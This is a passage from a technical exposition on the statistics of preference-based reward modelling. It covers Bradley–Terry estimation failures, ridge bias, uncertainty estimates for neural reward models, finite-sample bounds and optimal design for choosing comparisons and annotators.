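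## Where the normal approximation fails

A wrong preference model or correlated labels change the covariance of the fitted parameters, but with enough data the estimation error is still approximately normal. The approximation requires the loss to have a single finite minimum and curvature in every direction, and the optimiser to reach that minimum. A leaderboard with few votes can violate some of these conditions, and a neural reward model usually violates most of them.

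### Directions that no comparison probes

With a linear reward, if some direction $v$ in parameter space satisfies $g^\top v=0$ for every comparison in the design, the loss is flat along $v$ and its Hessian $H$ is singular.

Some flat directions are harmless, such as adding the same constant to every score on a leaderboard, which a normalisation rules out. The *pseudoinverse* $H^+$ inverts $H$ in the directions where it has curvature and is zero in the others. The variance of a score difference is then $g^\top H^+g/n$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, point out that this formula works as long as the comparisons connect all the items.

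The same formula is dangerous when the flat direction matters. Return to the rewards for length and headings, and suppose that all 1,000 comparisons are between a long response with headings and a short one without. Every $g$ is $(1,1)$, and if the judges are indifferent,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^+=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula correctly gives a standard error of 0.063 for $\theta_1+\theta_2$, but it gives zero for $\theta_1-\theta_2$, about which the data contain no information. A developer can catch this mistake by checking whether $HH^+g=g$. If the equality fails, $g$ is not a linear combination of the gradient differences in the data, and the standard error should be infinite.

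Error bars on single rewards can instead be too wide for comparing responses. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses to one prompt have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them gives information only about the second coefficient, so the uncertainty of either reward is unbounded even though their difference may be known precisely. Subtracting the features of a reference response before computing the error bar removes the problem.

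### When one side wins every comparison

Suppose a new model wins its first 20 votes against an established one. Raising its score always makes those 20 wins more probable, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the estimates are finite exactly when the items cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) builds on this condition.

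To check this, draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison and look for paths along the arrows:

| Paths between items A and B | Fitted probability that A beats B |
|---|---|
| In both directions | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Only from A to B | 1 |
| None | Arbitrary |

A standard algorithm finds all the paths in time proportional to the cube of the number of items. Butler and Whelan then drop the comparisons with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1 and fit the rest as usual. They add that a fitting routine usually reaches its iteration limit because some estimates are not finite.

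A routine that stops without reporting a problem is worse, because the standard error it gives depends on the stopping rule. If it stops at $\hat u=10$ after the 20 wins, the curvature there is so small that the inverse Hessian gives a standard error of 33. At $\hat u=15$ it would give about 400. An exact calculation is more useful. A model that won less than 86% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of winning 20 out of 20, so the data support a lower limit of about 1.8 for $u$ and no upper limit.

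When the reward is linear in features, the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite or non-unique if some non-zero $\theta$ gives $\theta^\top g\ge0$ for every comparison, where $g$ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, give two reasons this happens. More features give more ways to separate the labels by chance. Large reward differences make the labels more predictable, so the true parameter, or one close to it, may separate them.

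Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that when the labels are fair coin tosses and the features are in general position, the chance of separation is exactly one half at two comparisons per parameter, or 8,192 comparisons for 4,096 features. Stronger preferences require more comparisons. For standard normal feature differences, Chardon and colleagues prove that the estimate exists with high probability once the number of comparisons $n$ exceeds a constant times $Rd$, and usually does not exist if $n$ is much smaller. Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $R$ is the length of the true parameter vector, which is also the standard deviation of the reward difference.

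A finite estimate can still be badly centred. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, study the same setting and separate the direction of $\theta$ from its length. As $R$ grows, the direction becomes easier to estimate and the length harder. Maximum likelihood also tends to overestimate the length, by approximately

$$\frac{d}{2R\,q'(R)\,n},\qquad q'(R)=\mathbb E\big[z^2\sigma'(Rz)\big],$$

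where $z$ is a standard normal variable. Take $R=3$, 4,096 features and 160,000 comparisons, as many as in HH-RLHF. The bias is about 0.15, while the inverse Hessian gives the length a standard error of only 0.015, so a nominal 95% interval would almost never contain the truth. The damage to predictions is slight, since a true preference of 95.3% becomes 95.9%.

The formula comes from a limit in which $d/n$ is first held constant and then becomes small. Chen and Mazumdar's simulations agree with it, but no one has yet proved that maximum likelihood must have this bias in finite samples. Chen and Mazumdar also construct an estimator without this bias, which estimates the direction and the length from separate parts of the data.

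### What a ridge penalty costs

A common remedy for flat directions and infinite estimates is to add $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ to the average loss. This *ridge penalty* grows without limit as the parameters do, so a finite minimum always exists, and with a linear reward it is unique. For the model with 20 wins out of 20, the estimated reward difference is 1.6 with $\lambda=0.1$, 3.4 with $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.2 with $\lambda=0.001$. The votes rule out small differences, but the developer's choice of $\lambda$ determines which larger value the estimate takes.

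Repeating the Taylor expansion with the penalty included gives

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\nabla L_n(\theta^*)+\lambda\theta^*\big).$$

The first term in the second bracket is label noise. The second term is a bias of $-\lambda(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\theta^*$, which pulls the estimate towards zero and is largest where the curvature is low. The bias does not shrink with more labels unless the developer also reduces $\lambda$. An ordinary interval stays correctly centred only if $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$.

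In the original data on length and headings, with 900 comparisons of one type and 100 of the other, the curvature is 0.45 along the sum of the two parameters and 0.05 along their difference. A penalty of $\lambda=0.05$ shrinks the sum by 10% and the difference by half. It also halves the standard error of the difference, from 0.2 to 0.1:

| True $\theta_1-\theta_2$ | Average ridge estimate | Root-mean-square error with ridge | Without ridge |
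|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The penalty gives a better estimate when the true difference is small. But when the true difference is 0.4, a 95% interval built from the smaller standard error contains it only about half the time.

In a completely flat direction, the ridge estimate is zero whatever the labels, so its sampling variance is also zero. The sandwich covariance of the penalised estimate correctly gives this variance, but it doesn't measure how wrong the estimate might be.

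### Networks with more parameters than comparisons

InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts yielded fewer than 1.2 million comparisons for a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Each comparison adds curvature along a single direction $g$, so the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(u_i)\,g_ig_i^\top$ contributes no curvature in at least 99.98% of the dimensions. The rest of the Hessian, which contains $\nabla^2u$, can add positive or negative curvature, but it shrinks as the network learns to predict its training labels.

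Some of this flatness is harmless. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any reward. Other flat directions change the rewards of new responses but not those of the training responses. Two training runs can then fit the labels equally well but produce reward models that score a new response differently.

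A network this large can often predict every training label correctly, and the loss may then have no finite minimizer. Developers therefore stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so the sandwich formula no longer applies.

Early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, a gradient step of size 1 multiplies the remaining distance by $1-h$. In the length and headings example, ten steps from zero cover 99.7% of the distance along the sum of the parameters and 40% along their difference. In a flat direction the parameters stay at their starting point, so the final reward depends on the random seed used to initialize them.

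Theory can instead bound the error in the predicted probabilities, which does not require a unique parameter. Sun and colleagues prove such a bound for networks that map a fixed embedding to a reward. It allows training to stop short of the global minimum, provided the remaining excess loss is small. The error is a KL divergence between true and predicted label probabilities, with very large log ratios capped, and up to logarithmic factors it shrinks like

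$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}},$$

where $d$ is the embedding dimension, $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the true preference probabilities and $\alpha$ measures how rarely they come close to 0 or 1. With $\beta=2$, $\alpha=1$ and 4,096 dimensions, a hundredfold increase in data reduces this factor by less than half a per cent. The theorem establishes that the predictions converge, but it cannot supply an error bar.

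### Substitute error bars and their calibration

The simplest substitute is to freeze all but the last layer of the network and treat that layer as a linear reward. A developer can then compute a sandwich covariance for a few thousand weights. The *Laplace approximation* adds a Bayesian prior on the weights, which acts as a ridge penalty. It approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred on the penalised estimate, with covariance $\frac1n(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. In a flat direction, the sandwich gives an unreasonable variance of zero. The Laplace approximation gives the more reasonable $1/(n\lambda)$, but this is just the prior variance.

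An *ensemble* is a set of reward models whose disagreement is used as the error bar. If the members are trained on the same labels and differ only in their random starting points, their disagreement does not measure label noise. Linear members trained to the same unique minimum would agree perfectly, even if a new set of labels would change all of them. Training each member on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons makes the disagreement reflect label noise.

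| Method | Source of the reported spread | Errors omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer sandwich | Variation in the observed gradients | Errors in the learned features, bias from a penalty |
| Last-layer Laplace | Curvature and the prior | Errors in the learned features, correlation between labels |
| Ensemble of heads on a frozen network, same labels | Random starting points | Label noise, errors in the learned features |
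| Ensemble of whole networks, resampled labels | Label noise and starting points | Bias shared by all members |

None of these methods detects that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong for the responses in question.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods of estimating uncertainty on reward models built from Qwen3 networks of up to 32 billion parameters. The methods are 20 small heads on a frozen network, eight low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify all the layers), random dropout in a DPO policy, and a last-layer Laplace approximation. The models were trained on three preference datasets with roughly 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

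The Laplace approximation scored best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of heads on one of the datasets. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen network did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Predicted probabilities typically differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. Upper and lower bounds overshot by less than 4 points on average, although this error rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the generic 32-billion-parameter network. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from larger networks to their greater overconfidence.

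These results are weaker evidence for the error bars than they seem. The calibration measure for bounds penalises a lower bound only when it lies above the observed frequency, so a bound of 0% always passes, and the measure does not test whether a nominal 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time. The Laplace version also drops the weights $\sigma'(u)$ from the Hessian to save computation. These weights never exceed 1/4, so the standard errors are at most half those from the proper Hessian wherever the data outweigh the prior. The Laplace bounds then use half of this standard error, whereas the bounds for the ensemble of heads and the dropout method use two standard deviations.

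Combining the extremes of separate intervals for each response also distorts the interval for their reward difference. It ignores errors that the two responses share, which cancel in the difference. In an ensemble, the shared error can be an arbitrary constant, because adding a constant to all of one member's rewards leaves the preference loss unchanged. *RewardUQ* limits these constants with a penalty that centres the rewards near zero, but measuring the spread of reward differences would remove them exactly.

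The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the last-layer Laplace approximation assumes a single normal peak and ignores uncertainty in the features, but cites evidence that even this minimal treatment reduces overconfidence in ReLU networks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), uncertainties from an ensemble of just two networks tracked a robot's failures much better than those from a last-layer Laplace approximation. This suggests that the feature uncertainty this approximation ignores can be large, although the comparison used only the diagonal of the Hessian, which discards correlations between weights, and robot control may differ from reward modelling.

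### Labels without noise

If the truly better response wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry likelihood has no finite optimum, however many labels there are. The true parameter predicts every label correctly, so multiplying it by ever larger numbers drives the preference loss to zero. The labels also don't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward changes none of them. In DPO, training a policy flexible enough to fit the labels would push the probability of each losing response towards zero for any $\beta>0$.

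Noise-free labels can still locate some parameters very precisely. One example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from pairs of draws, when the judge always prefers the draw with the higher probability density. That draw is the one closer to the mean, so each label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on. The mean must therefore lie between the nearest midpoints below and above it.

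With 1,000 pairs, that interval is about 0.0035 wide on average, while the average of all 2,000 draws has a standard error of 0.022. Ten times as many pairs would make the interval ten times narrower but reduce the standard error only by a factor of 3.2. The error of an average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ because individual errors partly cancel, whereas the distance to the nearest of $n$ midpoints shrinks like $1/n$.

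*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* proves this rate under strict assumptions. The same parameter must govern both the distribution of the responses and the preferences, every change in the parameter must reverse some preferences, and near-ties must be common enough to determine the parameter precisely. Normal distributions with known covariance and Laplace distributions with known scale satisfy these assumptions. In $d$ dimensions, the error for the normal case is of order $d^{3/2}/n$, up to logarithmic factors, once $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. A matching lower bound proves that no estimator can improve the dependence on $n$.

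An exponential distribution does not qualify, because its density always falls as the value rises. The smaller draw therefore wins whatever the parameter is, and the labels contain no information. The precision also depends on how the developer uses the labels. Combining the logistic preference loss with the likelihood of the draws gives a finite estimate even when the labels have no noise, because the likelihood keeps the estimate from diverging. In the normal and Laplace cases this estimate converges to the truth, but only at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate and with a sandwich covariance.

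Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, replace comparisons with a label on each draw, "good" if its density exceeds a threshold and "bad" otherwise. The labels determine the boundary between good and bad draws to within about $1/n$. The parameter can be estimated equally precisely only if moving it by a small distance $t$ changes the labels of a share of draws proportional to $t$. If the share were proportional to $t^2$, the error would shrink only at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate.

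These quality labels work for the exponential distribution, but preferences do not. Two different parameters can produce the same boundary, but the likelihood of the draws differs between them. Jourdan and Flammarion also give an example in which preferences are more informative than quality labels. If the threshold is unknown, pairing each good draw with a bad one turns the labels into preferences and keeps the fast rate for normal and Laplace distributions. Under noise-free quality labels, the smooth logistic estimator may converge to the wrong parameter.

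Human preference labels are far from this ideal. If 1% of the labels in the 1,000-pair example were wrong, about ten would place the mean on the wrong side of a midpoint, and usually no value would satisfy all the constraints. An AI judge that always returns the same label for the same pair removes the random noise, but the fast rate would still require its choices to follow the assumed reward exactly.

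### Guarantees for a finite number of comparisons

The asymptotic covariance does not reveal how many comparisons are enough for it to be accurate. Finite-sample bounds hold at every $n$, but they are much looser. For a linear reward, Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}.$$

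Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the data, $L$ is the maximum length of a feature vector, $B$ is the maximum allowed length of $\theta$, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. No single reward can exceed $LB$ in absolute value. If $\lambda=0$, which is allowed when $\Sigma$ is invertible, the left side is the root-mean-square error of the reward differences in the data. With a positive $\lambda$, the bound also covers flat directions, where it relies on the assumption that $\theta$ has length at most $B$.

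The constant $\gamma$ is the curvature weight $\sigma'$ at a reward difference of $LB$. It shrinks almost exponentially as rewards grow, and the bound grows with $1/\gamma$. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces $C$ with explicit numbers and removes the term $\lambda B^2$, but its bound still contains $1/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest curvature weight that any comparison in the data could have under the allowed parameters.

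Large-sample theory gives a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{d/(sn)}$ if every comparison has curvature weight $s$. The table shows what multiplies $\sqrt{d/n}$ in each case, leaving out the smaller terms in the bound:

| Largest reward difference | Smallest weight $\zeta$ | Finite-sample bound, $1/\zeta$ | Large-sample error if all comparisons are this one-sided | Large-sample error if all are even |
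|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 22 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 148 | 2 |

Part of the increase is real, since one-sided comparisons determine reward differences poorly. The rest arises because the proofs allow for labels as noisy as coin tosses together with curvature as low as that of the most one-sided comparison. No comparison can have both, because $\sigma'(u)$ is both the variance of the label and the curvature.

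With 4,096 features, 160,000 comparisons and reward differences between −5 and 5, the explicit 95% bound on the error in a reward difference is about 25. That error cannot exceed 10 if the fitted differences also lie in this range, so the bound is useless as an error bar. The large-sample error for evenly matched responses is 0.32.

Assumptions about the features can replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one. If reward differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, many comparisons are still close, and the average curvature weight is about 0.075. The largest of 160,000 differences would probably exceed 20 and have a weight below one in 100 million, but it would hardly affect the average. Chardon and colleagues use this kind of spread to obtain sharp results for normal features and some other regular distributions. They also note that some exponential dependence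 is unavoidable if we assume only that the features have light tails.

For nonlinear rewards, the bound of Zhu and colleagues contains an error term that remains even with infinite data. Chen and colleagues remove this term for large enough $n$, if the allowed parameter vectors have bounded length, the reward and its derivatives are bounded, and the average of $gg^\top$ at the true parameter has a positive smallest eigenvalue. They also give a version of the bound that uses the fitted parameters instead of the unknown true ones, so a developer can compute it. But with more parameters than comparisons, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the theorem does not apply.

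## What makes a comparison informative

The formulas so far take the comparisons as given and work out the covariance of the fitted parameters. A developer who still has labels to buy can use the formulas in the other direction, and look for comparisons that will make the covariance small. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the labels are independent, the large-sample covariance is the inverse of the *information matrix*

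$$\mathcal I=\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(u_i)\,g_ig_i^\top,$$

which is $n$ times the loss Hessian $H$. Each comparison therefore adds $\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top$.

The factor $\sigma'(u)$, the variance of the label, is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. For the same $g$, a comparison with even odds adds about 25 times as much information as one with 99:1 odds. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken a pair with an obvious winner to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player's strength.

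The factor $gg^\top$ grows with the square of the gradient difference. If the outcomes are equally uncertain, a pair of responses that differ by two headings adds four times as much information about the reward for headings as a pair that differ by one.

How much a label is worth also depends on the labels the developer already has. Let $v=g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}g$ be the current variance of a reward difference. One more label on that comparison reduces it to

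$$\frac{v}{1+\sigma'(u)\,v}.$$

In the data on length and headings, one more label of the common kind, with $g=(1,1)$, reduces the variance of that kind's reward difference by 0.1%, while one more label of the rare kind, with $g=(1,-1)$, reduces the variance of the rare kind's reward difference by 1%.

### Similar quality is not enough

The common advice to compare responses of similar quality is good when $g$ is fixed. On a leaderboard, $g$ has the same length for every pair, so votes on a new model are most informative when its opponents are about as strong as it is.

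The advice can fail when the developer also chooses how much the responses differ. Let $\theta$ be the reward for each correct citation, and suppose the two responses differ only in that one has $x$ more citations. Then $u=\theta x$ and $g=x$, and the information about $\theta$ is

$$x^2\sigma'(\theta x)=\frac{u^2\sigma'(u)}{\theta^2}.$$

At a tie this is zero. Two responses with the same number of citations produce a coin toss whatever a citation is worth. At the other extreme, the response with far more citations always wins, and the label is again useless. To find the best difference, set the derivative of $\log\big(u^2\sigma'(u)\big)$ to zero. Since $\sigma''(u)=\sigma'(u)(1-2\sigma(u))$, this gives

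$$\frac2u+1-2\sigma(u)=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\,\big(2\sigma(u)-1\big)=2.$$

The solutions are $u\approx\pm2.40$, where the better response wins 92% of the time. With $\theta=1$:

| Extra citations | Chance of winning | Information about $\theta$ | Labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 2,030 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 950 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 980 |
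| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 1,420 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 4,500 |

A developer doesn't need to hit the optimal 92:8 split exactly, because any split between about 75:25 and 99:1 provides at least half of the maximum information. If every available pair is less one-sided than 92:8, the pair with the largest difference is best.

With several features, $\theta^\top\big[\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top\big]\theta=u^2\sigma'(u)$, so the same function gives the information about the overall scale of the rewards. If every comparison were an exact tie, the labels could not determine that scale. Ties and near-ties are still informative about other directions in $\theta$, provided the responses differ in their features. Suppose a rude remark lowers the reward by as much as three citations raise it. A rude response with three extra citations then ties with a polite one, and labels on this pair determine the weight of citations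 relative to politeness very efficiently.

### Four criteria for a design

A matrix has no single size, so a developer who wants a "small" covariance has to decide which errors matter. A design that gives share $w_i$ to comparison $i$ has

$$H=\sum_iw_i\,\sigma'(u_i)\,g_ig_i^\top,$$

and $n$ labels give a covariance of $H^{-1}/n$. The standard criteria each reduce this matrix to one number:

| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | Errors it keeps small |
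|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | Determinant of $H^{-1}$ | All parameters jointly (the volume of the uncertainty ellipsoid) |
| A-optimality | Trace of $H^{-1}$ | The average parameter |
| G-optimality | Largest $g^\top H^{-1}g$ over a list of comparisons | The least certain reward difference |
| c-optimality | $c^\top H^{-1}c$ for a chosen vector $c$ | One quantity of interest, $c^\top\theta$ |

They can lead a developer to choose quite different comparisons to label. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels to divide between pairs that differ only in headings, which judges don't care about, and pairs that differ only in one factual error, where judges prefer the accurate response 90% of the time. The curvature weight is 0.25 for the heading pairs and 0.09 for the factual-error pairs.

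| Criterion | Labels on headings | Labels on errors | Standard error, headings | Standard error, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 500 | 500 | 0.089 | 0.149 |
| A | 375 | 625 | 0.103 | 0.133 |
| G | 265 | 735 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| c, for errors only | 0 | 1,000 | Undefined | 0.105 |

A developer who has already bought 375 labels on headings and 625 on errors would buy the next one on headings under D-optimality and on errors under G-optimality. The c-optimal design gives the most precise estimate of the reward for errors but leaves the reward for headings unknown.

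Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, call D-optimality the most widely used criterion. One attraction is that the D-optimal design doesn't depend on the units of the features, whereas measuring length in pages instead of words can change the A-optimal design. Another is that D-optimality gives a simple measure of a design's efficiency, the $d$-th root of the determinant of $H$ under that design divided by the largest possible determinant, where $d$ is the number of parameters. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many labels as the best design for the same precision. In the example, the G-optimal split has a D-efficiency of 88%.

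A design is D-optimal exactly when no available comparison has a score $\sigma'(u)\,g^\top H^{-1}g$ greater than $d$ (the *equivalence theorem*). If some comparison scores higher than $d$, moving labels to it improves the design. The 500:500 split is D-optimal because $d = 2$ and both kinds of comparison score exactly 2.

None of these criteria takes account of how much a parameter error would lower the value objective $J$.

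### A design that depends on the answer

The weights $\sigma'(u)$ depend on the true parameters, which the developer is collecting labels to learn. When the best design depends on unknown parameters in this way, statisticians call it *locally* optimal (*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, 2019).

The dependence can be strong even with three models, A, B and C. If they are equally good, the D-optimal design gives each pair a third of the labels. If A is better than B by the same margin as B is better than C, the share for A–C falls as the margin grows, and it reaches zero when A beats B, and B beats C, about 74% of the time. Beyond that point, the result of A against C is too predictable to be worth a label, so the design gives half of the labels to A–B and half to B–C.

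*Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, by Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, reviews 25 years of attempts to deal with this dependence and concludes that the problem remains largely unresolved. The simplest approach is to assume that judges are indifferent between all responses, which means setting the parameters to zero. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) points out that this turns the Bradley–Terry information matrix into that of a linear model. Every $\sigma'(u)$ is then 1/4, and only the *design matrix* $\sum_ig_ig_i^\top$ matters. The developer can choose all the comparisons before seeing any labels, but this method overrates pairs with very large differences.

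Another approach is to average over a prior. Atkinson and Woods describe designs that maximise the average log determinant over plausible parameter values. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) simplify this by replacing the choice probabilities with their average under an uninformative prior. For two options that average is one half, which brings back the weight of 1/4. The average of $p(1-p)$ is lower than 1/4, however, and falls as the feature difference grows. Suppose two pairs have feature differences in the same direction, but the second difference is five times as large, so $u$ has a prior standard deviation of 1 for the first pair and 5 for the second. The simplification gives the second pair 25 times as much information as the first, while averaging $\sigma'(u)$ itself gives it about 9 times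 as much.

With a pilot sample, the developer can instead estimate $\theta$, insert the estimate into the weights and design the remaining comparisons. A sequential method repeats this after every label or batch. For D-optimality, each step is easy to compute because

$$\det\big(\mathcal I+\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top\big)=\det(\mathcal I)\,\big(1+\sigma'(u)\,g^\top\mathcal I^{-1}g\big).$$

The best next comparison has the largest product of two variances: that of its label and that of its estimated reward difference.

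Plug-in designs are risky when the preference model is wrong. The judges described earlier choose A over B and B over C 80% of the time but split evenly between A and C. If the pilot contains only A–B and B–C, the fitted model predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. The D-optimal rule then never selects A–C, the comparison that would reveal the error, so the fitted A–C gap stays at 2.77. If the pilot instead covers all three pairs equally, the same rule eventually assigns about 29% of labels to A–C, and the gap converges to about 0.96.

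Atkinson and Woods warn that a design with only as many distinct conditions as parameters cannot be used to check the model. Choosing some of the comparisons at random is an easy safeguard.

### Inference when past labels choose the next comparison

The basic limit theorem assumes independent comparisons. When comparisons are chosen sequentially, an unusual early label changes the estimate and therefore which comparisons follow, so the loss gradients are no longer independent.

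If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a weaker property still holds. Past labels may determine the next comparison's $g$, but given $g$, the prediction error at the true parameter still averages to zero, and so does the loss gradient. The sum of the gradients is therefore a *martingale*, a running sum whose next step always has mean zero given its history. The central limit theorem for martingales requires, as with a list of comparisons fixed in advance, that no single comparison dominates the sum and that the average information, $\mathcal I/n$, converges to a fixed, invertible matrix. If the estimate is also consistent, its covariance is the same inverse Hessian that the developer would have obtained by fixing the final design in advance.

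Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019), in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*, prove that sequential D-optimal selection meets these requirements for a class of models that includes logistic regression. If the sets of available conditions and allowed parameters are compact (closed and bounded) and the model satisfies some continuity assumptions, the estimates converge to the true parameter and the design converges to the locally D-optimal one. The estimates are also asymptotically normal if the true parameter is not on the boundary of the allowed set and the model is smooth enough.

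The requirement that the information settles down is easy to violate. Suppose a leaderboard collects 100 votes comparing a new model with an equally good rival. It drops the pair if the new model loses most of them, and otherwise collects 900 more. The first 100 votes estimate the reward difference with a standard error of 0.2. The later votes pull a high first estimate back towards zero, but a low one stands, so the final estimate averages −0.07 instead of 0. Its distribution is wide below zero and narrow above, and collecting 100 times as many votes at both stages would shrink the errors without changing that shape. The amount of information remains random however large the sample, because it depends on which model won the first stage.

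The analysis also depends more on the assumptions about labels when comparisons are selected sequentially. If the model is wrong, the prediction error for a given comparison no longer averages to zero, so the sum is not a martingale. The pseudo-true parameter can then also depend on the pilot, as it does for A, B and C. If one judge supplies many labels, that judge's earlier choices help to predict the next error.

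Finite-sample error bounds also need care when the choice of comparisons depends on earlier labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use a bound that is valid only if the choice does not depend on the labels. Their main algorithm therefore ends by collecting a new label for every comparison it selected in its main rounds, and fits the final reward to those new labels alone. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this relabeling by using a confidence ellipsoid that remains valid at every step of an adaptive procedure. They build it from the design matrix, which takes little computation to update because its terms don't depend on the estimate. Using the design matrix also makes the ellipsoid loose, for the same reason as other finite-sample bounds: its squared radius grows in proportion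 to the inverse of the smallest possible curvature weight.

### Selection rules on language-model data

Shen and colleagues compared eight ways to select comparisons for a reward model. Four of them correspond closely to the factors in the information formula:

| Rule | Comparisons selected |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Predicted probability closest to 50% |
| Maximum difference | Largest predicted $\lvert u\rvert$ |
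| Design matrix | Largest determinant of $\sum gg^\top$ |
| D-optimal | Largest determinant of $\sum\sigma'(u)\,gg^\top$ |

The entropy rule does not use $g$, and the design-matrix rule does not use $\sigma'(u)$. The maximum-difference rule selects the best and worst responses, which can help find high rewards, but the resulting labels are often predictable. A "past-aware" version of the D-optimal rule also includes the information from earlier rounds.

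The experiments used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B to prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, with existing reward models in place of human judges. In each round, Shen and colleagues used the rules to select 125 to 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000, and retrained a small network on top of fixed text embeddings using all the labels so far. They then measured how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good the response it ranked highest was.

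The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures across the models and datasets, and their results varied less between runs than those of the alternatives. They also improved when labels arrived in smaller batches, which allow the weights to be updated more often.

Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair responses to different prompts. This made labelling more efficient for most combinations of rule and model. The entropy rule improved the most, but the D-optimal rules still performed best. A plausible reason for the entropy rule's improvement is that when two responses to the same prompt have nearly equal rewards, they are often nearly identical, so $g$ is small. Responses to different prompts usually differ much more, even when their rewards are close.

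It is less clear that this would work with people. A reward model scores every response on one scale, so it can compare a recipe with a legal answer, but a person may have no such scale. Some of the information in these labels is also about how rewards differ between prompts, which does not affect the best policy for any given prompt.

All the D-optimal calculations here treat the network's last hidden layer as fixed features, even though training changes that layer after each round. Shen and colleagues suggest that this works because the reward is already close to linear in the embeddings. In their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep networks.

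### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators differ in how consistently they choose the better response. A common model gives each annotator a *rationality* $b$, and assumes that they prefer the first response with probability $\sigma(bu)$. One label then adds

$$b^2\sigma'(bu)\,gg^\top.$$

For a given comparison, this is proportional to $(bu)^2\sigma'(bu)$, the function from the citation example. The most informative annotator is therefore the one who would choose the better response about 92% of the time. On a pair with $u=2$, an annotator with $b=1$ provides nearly five times as much information as one with $b=3$, whose answer is almost certain in advance. When the two responses are equally good, the more rational annotator is always more informative. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most rational annotator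 is not always the best one to ask.

Their algorithm uses sequential D-optimality to select each comparison together with its annotator, and lets an annotator's rationality vary with the topic. They prove that the estimates are asymptotically normal with the D-optimal covariance if the reward is linear and the rationalities are known.

In a simulation with five parameters, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, the determinant of the covariance was about 34,000 times larger under random selection than under dual selection. The fifth root of that ratio is about 8, so random selection would need roughly eight times as many labels as dual selection for the same precision. Selecting only the comparisons would need about 1.5 times as many labels as dual selection, and the design-matrix rule with random annotators would need about 2.4 times as many.

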